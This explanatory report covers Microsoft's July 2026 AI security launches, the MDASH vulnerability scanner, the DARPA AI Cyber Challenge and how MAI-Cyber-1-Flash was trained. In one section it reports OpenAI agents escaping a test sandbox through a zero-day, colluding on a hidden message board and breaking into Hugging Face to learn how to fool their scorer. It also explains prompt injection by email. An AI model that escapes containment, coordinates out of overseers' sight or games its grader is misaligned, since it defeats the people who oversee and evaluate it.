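# Microsoft's AI security initiatives of July 2026: Project Perception, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the FORGE Lab and the External Red Team Alliance

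## What Microsoft announced on 27 July 2026, and why then

On 27 July 2026, at an event in San Francisco, Microsoft announced a security product, an AI model, a research group and a funding programme. Project Perception is a system of AI agents that find, judge and fix security risks across an organisation. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and acting on what it finds. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is the first model that Microsoft trained specifically for cybersecurity. The FORGE Lab researches how to find software flaws automatically. The External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, makes gifts to university labs and recruits outside specialists to test AI systems.

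Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, presented Perception and the new model. *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* (Foley, 2026) described Perception as the first major security product under Gallot, who had rejoined the company from Google in February. David Weston, corporate vice-president for AI security, demonstrated Perception and made the day's main argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* opens with his words, "you need agents to fight agents". Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that built the model, spoke about its test results. Taesoo Kim, who leads FORGE, spoke for the lab. He is a Georgia Tech professor whose team had won a US government contest in automated flaw-finding the previous summer.

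Three of the four announcements are connected through MDASH, a multi-model agentic scanning harness that Microsoft already had. It searches source code for flaws, proves them and proposes fixes. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* credits its development to FORGE. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) explains that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash runs inside the harness and handles most of the work, while a larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, handles the hardest cases. MDASH's findings then go to Perception. In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, an interview about FORGE, Kim said that Perception checks whether a probable flaw in the code exists in the systems the organisation actually runs, given the layout of its network. EXTRA is not part of this process because its testers examine AI systems themselves.

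### Flaws, proofs and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner did not intend. A suspicious line of code may not be a vulnerability, because an attacker may have no way to reach it or to create the conditions under which it misbehaves. Security researchers therefore ask for a proof of concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability, usually by crashing the program. In Kim's example, the program is a PDF viewer and the proof is a specially made PDF. A developer who doubts the report can open the file and watch the viewer crash.

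A crash shows that the flaw is real, but not how much harm an attacker could do with it. That depends on whether someone can write an exploit, which is an attack that uses the flaw to do something like take control of the program or steal data. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that FORGE was working on automating exploit writing, partly because a working exploit is a good way to test a patch. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, and it protects people only once they install it. Researchers call a flaw a zero-day when the software's maker does not yet know about it and so has no patch.

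The models do this work within a harness, the software that divides up the tasks, gives the agents their tools and checks their results. Microsoft reported that MDASH with the new model reproduced 96% of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a public benchmark. That score reflects the combined performance of two models and the harness.

Microsoft labels Perception's agents red, blue and green, following what Foley points out is common usage in the trade. A red team attacks its own organisation, with permission, to find the ways in before a criminal does. A blue team defends, mostly by investigating alerts and deciding which of them deserve attention. The green agents handle repairs. Weston said in Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* that the company still had to "earn the right" to make such systems more autonomous.

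### Two meanings of "AI security"

The phrase "AI security" covers both using AI to defend software and networks and making AI systems safe from attack or misuse. Microsoft (2026) listed both kinds of work in a round-up of its security news for July. Project Perception was an example of the first. An example of the second was a new filter for email that carries hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the assistant obeys those instructions, the sender has taken over a tool that may have access to the recipient's files. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

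Perception, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and FORGE all serve the first purpose. EXTRA mostly serves the second, though some of the 18 labs Microsoft chose for it study how AI can help defenders. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that finding many of the worst failures of AI systems takes more specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge than one internal team can have. One of the other labs belongs to Emily Tseng at the University of Washington. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) says her research concerns digital safety and the design of systems that anticipate misuse.

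"Red teaming" also has two meanings here. Perception's red agents attack a customer's network, while Microsoft's AI Red Team, the group of people behind EXTRA, attacks AI models, for instance by trying to get one to help a criminal. Both are relevant to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. The AI Red Team tested it before release because a model that finds flaws for a defender could find them for anyone. A high score for finding flaws is not evidence that the model resists misuse, so the two claims need separate support.

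### Why cheaper discovery helps both sides

Microsoft's stated reason for acting was economic. In *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, Gallot wrote that the cost of attacking was falling while the amount to be secured kept growing. Suleyman and Gallot concluded that scanning occasionally and patching eventually no longer works.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains how AI agents make ordinary targets profitable to attack. Sophisticated exploits used to require rare expertise and a lot of manual effort, so defenders could assume that nobody would use one on an ordinary target such as a small firm. Agents can work through thousands of targets at once, so even a low success rate is profitable. An attempt is worth making when the chance of success times the value of a success exceeds the cost of trying. To use invented figures, if a break-in is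 worth $5,000 and an expert's time costs $10,000, the attack loses money even if it is certain to work. If an agent can make the attempt for $20, the attack is profitable when more than one attempt in 250 succeeds.

The same fall in price lets a software maker search all of its code instead of a sample, and search it again after every change. Defenders have the advantage of holding the source code and being able to look for flaws before the product ships, and one good patch shuts out every attacker who has no other way in. But an attacker needs only one way in, and a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it. "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone," OpenAI wrote when describing its own programme for defenders.

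By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities, found with its Claude models, to 680 open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026). It knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every repair, so the eventual share should be higher. Even so, vulnerabilities have been found much faster than they have been fixed, which is the best argument for products marketed as doing both.

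It is harder to say how far criminals had come with AI by July, because most of the public claims came from companies that sell security products. *Google Cloud sets out AI security plan with Gemini & Wiz* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's Francis deSouza cited one case, which Google's threat analysts had identified as the first known zero-day exploit built entirely with AI. A much larger demonstration, not carried out by criminals, became public eleven days before Microsoft's event.

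### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been running, with their usual refusals reduced, on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a zero-day in the one piece of software that connected it to the outside and used it to get out. They then used stolen credentials and further zero-days to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. They had no source code to study. OpenAI's first explanation was that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test.

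METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, changed that account. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer, rather than to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, but as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

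Microsoft's two launch posts do not mention the incident, and it cannot have prompted products that were a week from public preview. But it did supply outside evidence for the premise, because agents had found new flaws in live systems and chained them into a break-in that no person had directed. The conditions were unusual, since the agents had a leading laboratory's computing power and the normal safeguards were switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) nonetheless called it a "warning shot" and expected other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

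The incident also involves both meanings of AI security, since the attacker was an AI system that its owner had failed to contain. Hugging Face's security staff and their own agents detected and stopped the intrusion, then used open-source models to reconstruct it, which gives some support to Weston's slogan. But the incident is also a reason for caution about how freely Perception's agents act, since they too can change an organisation's systems.

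### The rival products

Microsoft came late to a crowded market. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work (Reuters, *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners*, 2026). Microsoft was a launch partner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, so it had access to the model it would claim to beat in July. On 30 April, Anthropic released a product more widely, opening Claude Security, a code scanner that also proposes fixes, to its enterprise customers (Anthropic, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026).

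OpenAI followed in May with Daybreak. According to CyberScoop, it offered three levels of access: the general GPT-5.5, the same model with wider permissions for verified defenders, and a more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems.

Google's offer was the closest to Microsoft's. Its AI Threat Defense platform, also from May, combined the Gemini models with the cloud security firm Wiz, the threat analysts of Mandiant and a code-fixing agent called CodeMender (Help Net Security, *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster*). Wiz already had a Red Agent, a Blue Agent and a Green Agent. On 21 July, six days before the San Francisco event, Google opened a preview of CodeMender. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) described the agent as scanning code, verifying each flaw with a working exploit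 in a sealed environment, and writing a patch for a developer to approve. Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small, cheap security model, the same day. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) said that only governments and trusted partners would get it at first, because attackers could also use the technology.

So nearly every part of Microsoft's announcement, including the colours of the agents, had a counterpart already on offer. Microsoft could more plausibly claim that its reach was distinctive. Suleyman and Gallot cited 1.6 million customers and more than 100 trillion security signals a day. Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, Project Perception* interpreted the new model as part of an effort to depend less on other companies' expensive models, though GPT-5.4 still handled the difficult cases.

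### Microsoft's own record

Because Microsoft sells security products, its own security also invites questions. It began its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023, after serious breaches, to rebuild how it protects its systems and products. In its fourth progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), published on 10 July, Microsoft counted three objectives at their target, three near completion and twelve with significant progress.

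Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports the company's own counts of its progress. Phishing-resistant sign-in methods covered 99.97% of user-device pairs at the company, and staff had retired 1.4 million unused applications. They had also fixed more than 550,000 critical and high-risk vulnerabilities in open-source software, but the report doesn't give the number still outstanding, so this figure is a better measure of the work done than of how safe the company is.

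Microsoft had built an internal system of agents that adds information about identities, networks and running services to what tools such as MDASH find in source code, much as Perception would do for customers. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings. That is a good rate if they judged strictly, but Microsoft did not say how many findings there were or estimate how many flaws the system missed.

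## From a government contest to the MDASH code scanner, 2023 to June 2026

MDASH grew out of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run from 2023 to 2025 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Teams had to build systems that would find and repair flaws in open-source software without human intervention. Taesoo Kim's group, Team Atlanta, won, and several of its members then went to Microsoft and used what they had learned to build a code scanner.

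### How the contest worked

DARPA had held a similar contest between 2014 and 2016, but on simplified programs written for an artificial operating system. The new one used real projects, including the network analyser Wireshark and the file-transfer tool curl. The organisers planted flaws in the code for the competing systems to find. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems together found 22 of these flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found a real bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Seven of the 42 entrants went through to the final.

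Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the organisers' records and the finalists' code. Kim directed the study and some of its authors work at Microsoft, but the organisers and members of rival teams also worked on it. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored tasks contained 63 planted flaws, most of which the organisers had written by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. Systems had to search a whole codebase in 16 tasks and only a set of changes in the other 32, as a code reviewer would.

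The scoring gave the most points for work that would save developers the most effort. A proof of concept earned one or two points and a correct patch three to six. Correctly matching a proof of concept to its patch could earn up to seven more, and a wrong match could lose as many. Later submissions earned fewer points. The organisers then multiplied each task's total by 1 − (1 − *a*)⁴, where *a* is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. This reduced a team's score only slightly unless its wrong submissions far outnumbered its correct ones. A team that was right half the time kept 94% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time kept 87%.

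DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, a count that Zhang and colleagues later raised to 25. Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63.

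### What Team Atlanta built

Team Atlanta included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's entry as several systems working side by side. One searched C code, another searched Java, and a third handled both with a different method. Separate groups designed the systems to share as little as possible, so that a fault in one would not stop the others. The third system, which relied most heavily on language models, produced about 71% of the entry's verified results.

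All three combined language models with older methods, chiefly fuzzing and symbolic execution. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It rarely raises a false alarm, because each report comes from an actual crash, but it struggles when a program accepts only elaborately structured input. A language model can read the code and work out the format. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates, instruction by instruction, which values would lead to a chosen line. It fails on functions that cannot be run backwards. Kim's example was the web server NGINX, which checks whether some pieces of text match by comparing their hashes, short codes computed from the text. A language model can recognise the hashing function and suggest replacing it with a trivial one so that the analysis can continue.

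The team had not planned to depend on AI. Kim recalled on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that two years earlier they had tested every language model available and found none of them usable. In one test, they replaced the names in a piece of code with meaningless words, and the models lost track of what the code did. Around the time of the semifinal, newer models began to pass, even on code the team had written specially. The team then redesigned its system around agents. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that they used more than 100 billion tokens, the units of text that models process, on one OpenAI model alone. The final used fewer than five billion across all models, so nearly all of the 100 billion must have gone on development and testing.

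### Why it won

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to reliability rather than better technology. The Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space, and the two nearest rivals stopped scoring at around that point, probably because their machines ran out. Another finalist's system stopped for good when its central computer ran out of memory.

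Team Atlanta nearly had a failure too. One line of its code skipped any file whose path contained the word "fuzz", to avoid patching test programs by mistake. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, so that line would have switched off patching altogether.

To test how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (30 of 40 in C and 4 of 23 in Java). They concluded that a system that applied standard techniques reliably could have finished in the top three. The language models did add something, as six of the seven finalists each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, mostly where the system had information about which code had changed or where the input had to satisfy complicated rules. But the final score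 also reflects engineering and tactics, and nobody has separated these from skill at finding flaws.

Patching went less well. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a working proof of concept for each flaw and asked it for a fix. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, meaning that the program still built, the proof no longer crashed it and the project's own tests succeeded. Two experts then read the patches and found that 20 were wrong. Some capped an endless loop without correcting its cause. One stopped a crash in an image library but got the colours wrong at the edges. Team Atlanta's patches in the final did better, but about 16% of those were also wrong. So a tool that tests its own patches only by replaying the crash will overestimate how many flaws it has fixed.

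### The prize money and the move to Microsoft

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* said Team Atlanta had won "the $29.5 million DARPA AI Cyber Challenge". That figure is the total prize money for all teams across the whole contest. Professor Taesoo Kim's staff page at Georgia Tech lists the team's winnings as $2 million for reaching the final and $4 million for winning it, a total of $6 million. The team gave half of the $4 million to Kim's laboratory at Georgia Tech to continue the research.

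All seven finalists had to release their systems as open source, so any company could have taken the winning code, but Microsoft gained researchers. Kim, who had been a professor and a vice-president at Samsung, joined around the beginning of 2026 with current and former students and other professors. He told Microsoft's interviewer that he was attracted by the amount of code the company owned or hosted, including Windows and the code-sharing site GitHub. Four of his doctoral students instead started a company to check smart contracts, the programs that move money on blockchains.

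The newcomers joined Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team, where their task differed from the contest. Windows is a private codebase, so language models have not seen its source code in training, and its internal conventions are hard to infer from public software. Each report also has to be dealt with by a particular developer. Kim had told OpenSSF that many security tools fail because they raise so many false alarms that people stop using them.

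### The five stages of MDASH

Microsoft announced MDASH on 12 May 2026 as a sequence of five stages. Each one passes a shorter or better-supported list to the next.

| Stage | What enters | What the harness does | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Source code and the record of past changes to it | Indexes the code and works out where outside data can get in | A searchable index and a description of likely threats |
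| Scan | The index, the threats and the code paths worth checking | Auditor agents look for flaws | Candidate findings, each with a hypothesis and evidence |
| Validate | Candidate findings | Other agents argue for and against each one | Findings that survive the argument, with a level of confidence |
| Dedupe | Surviving findings | Groups reports of the same underlying flaw | One entry for each flaw |
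| Prove | Distinct findings | Writes inputs and runs the program on them | Flaws with a proof of concept, where the type of flaw allows one |

The stages do not depend on a particular model. In May, MDASH used one leading model for the heavy reasoning, smaller and cheaper models for arguments that had to be repeated many times, and a second leading model as an independent check. Microsoft could test a new model by changing a setting. The company therefore argued that most of the value lay in the harness, and noted that all the models behind its public benchmark score were on general sale. This suggests that the harness contributes a good deal, but Microsoft did not publish results for the same models without it, which would show how much.

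Engineers can also add plugins that supply knowledge the models lack. One plugin is for the Windows component that handles log files in the Common Log File System. A log file can trigger a flaw there only if it passes a series of format checks, and the plugin builds one that does. Without it, many suspected flaws in that component would have remained unconfirmed.

None of the five stages writes a patch, although Microsoft calls MDASH a system for both discovery and repair. In the contest, patches earned Team Atlanta more than twice as many points as proofs. Microsoft's May post does not report how many of MDASH's proposed fixes were correct, which is an important omission because many plausible patches failed expert review after the contest.

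### Why there are more than 100 agents

An agent told only to find bugs spends much of its effort deciding what counts as one. Kim said in the interview with Microsoft that it works faster with a narrow request, such as to find a flaw similar to a specific past one. In Kim's experience, a model given a hundred such requests in a single prompt checks each piece of code against every kind of flaw at once and can miss a real flaw. MDASH therefore uses a separate agent for each kind of flaw.

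The team built these agents from past vulnerabilities and the patches that fixed them. They compared the flaws that turned up in practice with those the existing agents could find, then had a research agent create new specialists for the flaws the existing agents missed. A general agent runs alongside the specialists, and Kim said it catches more than half of all the flaws. These tend to be shallow. The specialists look for the rest, which a general search would likely miss.

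This carries over a lesson from the contest. Team Atlanta had found it easier to build several specialised agents than one that was good at everything, and small models had often done better than large ones on its tasks. The approach is limited because specialists made from past flaws are best prepared for more flaws of the same sort. Kim named two kinds that remained difficult for agents in general. One is the side channel, where a program leaks a secret through, for example, its response time. The other is a mistake in following a formal specification, where the code may look sensible to anyone who has not read the specification closely.

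### How the agents debate a finding

The validation stage imitates an argument that Kim's team knew well. A researcher reports a crash, and the developer replies that the program is meant to behave that way, as the manual says. In MDASH, one agent defends the code as the developer would, while another argues, as someone who writes attacks would, that the behaviour is worth fixing because it affects security.

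If the agents agree, MDASH advances or drops the finding. If they remain divided, a vote decides, and MDASH marks the finding as less certain so that later stages put more effort into it. If the opposing agent tries and fails to refute a suspicion, Microsoft treats that suspicion as more credible.

Agreement between agents makes a finding more credible only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two agents running on the same model may misread a line in the same way, and their agreement would then be weak evidence. Using a second leading model reduces this risk, but models trained on similar material may still share blind spots. The agents can also reject real flaws during debate. When Microsoft examined the misses in a later benchmark run, it found that the validation stage had rejected ten genuine findings, in some cases because the auditor had described the danger too vaguely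 to defend. A buyer would therefore want to know the rate of missed flaws as well as the rate of false alarms.

### What counts as proof

MDASH counts a flaw as proved once it has a working proof of concept, which shows that an attacker can reach the faulty code and that an input can trigger the flaw. Kim had told OpenSSF that people underestimate this step. Finding suspicious code is fairly easy, and the team had spent most of its effort in the contest constructing the input that triggers the flaw.

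A program can misuse memory without crashing, so the prover can't rely on crashes alone. For C and C++ code, MDASH can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Other flaws have no equivalent tool. One that lets somebody bypass a security check may leave the program running normally, and Microsoft said that MDASH constructs proofs only where the type of flaw permits it. Some findings must therefore rest on the debate and on human review.

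Language models are a poor choice for some of the supporting work. To judge whether an attacker can reach a function, an agent needs the call graph, a map of which functions call which others. A model would have to read all the source code to produce one, which Kim described as extremely expensive. Conventional program analysis tools do it quickly and cheaply, and can also trace how data moves through a program. MDASH runs these tools separately and lets the agents query the results. The models are more useful for interpreting code, for instance noticing that two passages are meant to do the same job but only one does it properly.

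### One Windows flaw through the pipeline

A flaw that Microsoft patched in April 2026 shows why that kind of comparison helps. It was in the Windows service that sets up encryption keys for secure network connections. Microsoft rated it critical because an attacker could exploit it without logging in and the service runs with very high privileges.

A program requests memory from the system, stores its address and frees the memory, or returns it to the system, when finished. It must free the memory only once. The system may then assign the same memory to another part of the program, and freeing it again can corrupt whatever is there. In this case, the service copied a record that contained an address, but not the memory at that address. Two parts of the program were then responsible for freeing the same memory, and both freed it.

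Microsoft described what the auditors and the debate did, and the other steps here are inferred from how the stages work. The prepare stage has to identify the service as one that accepts data from strangers. The scan stage is difficult because the relevant code is spread over six files and each step that frees the memory looks correct by itself. The best clue was elsewhere in the same codebase, where code that copied a similar record also gave the copy its own memory. The auditor had to compare the two passages to detect that the faulty one lacked this step.

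In the debate, a defender of the code might object that only one of the two records ever reaches its clean-up routine. The other side would have to show a sequence of events in which both do. Since the code frees the memory in two places, different auditors could easily report two flaws. The dedupe stage should combine them, because one correction to the copying step fixes both. The prove stage would then supply an input that triggers both frees while a tool such as AddressSanitizer monitors the program.

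Microsoft presented this as a flaw that systems built on a single model had missed. The explanation is reasonable, since a model that sees one file at a time cannot compare it with others. But the post does not report testing a single model on the same code, so the claim rests on reasoning about how the systems are designed.

### The tests of May 2026

Microsoft published the results of three tests of MDASH on its own code, alongside a score on the public CyberGym benchmark. The first test used StorageDrive, a sample device driver that Microsoft uses when interviewing security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws and has never been published, so it should not have been in any model's training data. MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms.

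This was a single run on a small program, and agents' results vary between runs. An interview exercise also has to contain flaws that a good candidate can find in a reasonable time. If the 21 flaws were a random sample of all flaws of that kind, the result would be consistent with a true detection rate of about 85 to 100%. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but a small driver offers far fewer opportunities for them than Windows does.

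The other two tests measured recall, the share of known flaws that a search finds. Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components, which still contained flaws that were later fixed. The flaws came from five years of cases that the company's security response centre had confirmed.

| Test | Flaws found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log file component (clfs.sys) | 27 of 28 | 96% | about 82 to 99% |
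| Network component (tcpip.sys) | 7 of 7 | 100% | about 65 to 100% |

The intervals come from applying the standard Wilson formula to Microsoft's counts; Microsoft did not publish them. They show how much chance alone could have affected the results. The perfect score is weaker evidence than the 96% because it rests on only seven cases. A scanner that finds two-thirds of flaws on average would find all seven about one time in seventeen.

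The intervals also account only for error due to chance. The 35 cases are flaws that somebody had already found, so they favour the kinds that people or existing tools can find. The team had also built its specialist agents by studying past vulnerabilities and patches, and Microsoft did not say whether it had excluded the test cases from that material. If it had not, some agents were looking for flaws they had been designed around. Descriptions of old Windows flaws are also public, so a model may have been trained on them even though it was never trained on the source code.

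Recall also does not measure false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every line would score 100%. Microsoft did not say how many false alarms MDASH produced on these two components. The company cautioned that the figures show MDASH would have been useful in the past but do not by themselves predict that it will find the next flaws at the same rate. It considered new discoveries in Windows the better guide.

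### The Windows vulnerabilities of May and June

The May announcement listed 16 new vulnerabilities that Microsoft's engineers had found with MDASH. Ten were in the network component from the recall test. Microsoft rated four of the 16 critical, and an attacker could reach most of the 16 over a network without a password. Microsoft presented the list as part of that month's Patch Tuesday, its regular monthly release of security fixes, but by its own account it had fixed two of the four critical vulnerabilities in April.

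Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* added ten more vulnerabilities in June. They were spread more widely, across the Windows kernel, the Hyper-V virtual machine system, the Remote Desktop client and the directory service that many organisations use to manage accounts. Two of them scored 9.8 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale. Microsoft said it had found all ten before anyone exploited them.

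| What the flaw could let an attacker do | May list | June list |
|---|---|---|
| Run their own code from another machine | 5 | 7 |
| Crash or exhaust the system | 6 | 0 |
| Read information they should not see | 2 | 2 |
| Get round a security feature | 2 | 0 |
| Gain higher privileges | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

These 26 flaws are the best evidence from the period that MDASH does useful work. They were new, nobody had planted them as a test, and Microsoft considered them serious enough to patch. They were also in code that specialists had examined for years. Two of Microsoft's established groups of Windows attack researchers worked with the MDASH team to find them, and Microsoft said the system "helped researchers find" the first 16. It is unknown how many the researchers would have found in the same time without it.

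The lists do not show how much code MDASH searched, how many candidates it put forward or how many of them engineers rejected, so no success rate can be calculated from them. The fall from 16 to 10 does not mean much, because the first list may have included several months of work and the teams were choosing different targets.

### MDASH in Microsoft's development process

By June, the security work of teams responsible for Windows, the Azure cloud and Microsoft's identity systems routinely included running MDASH on the code that is hardest to review by hand. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that the company had designed it for its own developers from the beginning, and that any full-time employee could start a scan from a laptop. Windows developers found that it helped them discover real flaws faster, and began adding it to the automated process that builds and tests new code.

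That step is meant to let engineers handle a finding like any other piece of work. Microsoft connected MDASH to three of its existing products. In GitHub, a finding appears beside the proposed change that contains the flaw, where colleagues are already reviewing the code. In Azure DevOps, which many Microsoft teams use to manage their projects, a finding can block a build and create a task to fix the problem. In Microsoft Defender, security staff can rank it against other threats. A developer who learns of a flaw before the code ships can fix it without a public patch that customers would have to install.

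Such successes would not appear in the monthly lists, which cover flaws in products already in use. If MDASH works well at this earlier stage, much of its benefit will be invisible outside Microsoft.

Microsoft also rebuilt the pipeline between May and June, concentrating on the first two stages. MDASH became better at separating the code under examination from the code around it and at recognising where untrusted data comes in. The team made the call graph more reliable and added a routing step that leaves out agents irrelevant to the code, which saves money when there are more than a hundred of them. Proving remained the main bottleneck in benchmarks and in real use. Microsoft planned to connect MDASH to existing fuzzing services to reuse their working builds and collections of test inputs. That would bring it closer to the mixture of methods that had won the contest.

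In July, Endicott (2026) reported in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* that Microsoft was extending MDASH across Windows to find problems sooner and draft fixes faster, and that security updates would contain more fixes as a result. The updates did become much larger. In *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, Childs (2026) counted about 1,400 new vulnerabilities in Microsoft's October release and about 1,090 in November's. Those totals include flaws from every source, so they don't show how many MDASH found. The closest figure to a later false-alarm rate for MDASH is still the confirmation rate of more than 90% for Microsoft's wider internal system, which also uses other tools.

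Larger updates also create work for the people who install them. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what a patch fixed, and Childs thought AI was better at this than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is secret. Attackers were exploiting only one of November's flaws when the patches came out. The rest were likely to be most dangerous in the days after the release, on machines that didn't yet have the patches.

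## MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the cybersecurity model released in July 2026

Microsoft wanted its own model mainly to make scanning cheaper. The MDASH scanner already worked without one, and had found serious flaws in Windows using models that any company could buy. Suleyman and Gallot called the cost of tokens "the real constraint for defenders". Weston told Axios that Microsoft had built a small, specialised model to reduce the cost of scanning large codebases.

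Most of the technical detail comes from Microsoft's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), which covers the model's design, intended uses and test results. According to the card, the model reads and writes only text and works only inside MDASH, where it helps to find flaws, validate them, rank them by urgency and patch them.

### 137 billion parameters, 5 billion at a time

A model's parameters are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns input into output. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion to process each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts network. An ordinary, or dense, network uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token.

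The card does not give the number of experts. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the much larger model that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash descends from, describes layers with 512 experts each. The router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and the layer combines their outputs. The router and the experts learn together, and nobody assigns an expert a subject such as memory errors or web servers. Because routers tend to overuse a few experts, Microsoft added a penalty for uneven use during training.

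A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so MAI-Cyber-1-Flash needs about 10 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 274 billion. A server must still hold all 137 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. The design saves most when the server is busy, and a scanner with more than 100 agents can keep it busy.

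The model can process up to 256,000 tokens at once (its context length). At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 25,000 lines of code, minus the space used by instructions and the model's own reasoning. Large codebases have millions of lines, so MDASH still has to choose which files the model sees. If it leaves out a relevant file, the model may miss a flaw, however good it is.

### How Microsoft built it

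MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is the third model in its line. Microsoft released the parent model, a coding model called MAI-Code-1-Flash, on 2 June 2026 for use in its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot.

| Model | Parameters | Main training |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | About 1 trillion, 35 billion active | 30 trillion tokens of text and code, then 3.55 trillion more with an emphasis on science, mathematics and programming |
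| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 137 billion | About 2 million artificial tasks for coding agents, then practice in more than 150,000 software environments |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | 137 billion, 5 billion active | Security tasks and practice in environments where it can run code |

According to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), training of the coding model started from a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1. It is unclear how this worked, because MAI-Thinking-1 has about seven times as many parameters and further training does not by itself make a model smaller. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) lists "RKLD synthetic data" among the training material. The abbreviation probably refers to reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure developers use when they train a small model to match the outputs of a large one. Microsoft may have trained the small model to imitate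 its own large model in this way, though neither document confirms this.

Imitating its own model would be consistent with Microsoft's claim that it did not use this process, called distillation, to copy the abilities of other companies' models. Microsoft trained the model itself but, according to the data summary, used models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to label and sort training data and to write plain-language descriptions of public code.

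#### Practice on security tasks

The security training covered preparing a codebase for analysis, scanning it for vulnerabilities, writing proofs of concept and writing patches, which are similar to the jobs MDASH gives its agents. Microsoft chose these tasks because general training data contains few examples of such work, and it generated additional artificial tasks to make up for the shortage.

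Microsoft trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking system scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. An executable environment makes the scoring more reliable because the checker can run the code. For a proof of concept, the checker could build the program, run it on the model's input and see whether the expected crash occurs, so the model would get no reward for a persuasive explanation of a flaw that doesn't exist.

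Patches are harder to score because a wrong one can pass every automatic check, as research on the DARPA contest found. If Microsoft's environments relied on similar checks, the model would have been rewarded for some wrong patches and learned to write more of them. Neither the card nor the data summary explains how Microsoft scored patches or reports how many of the finished model's patches were correct.

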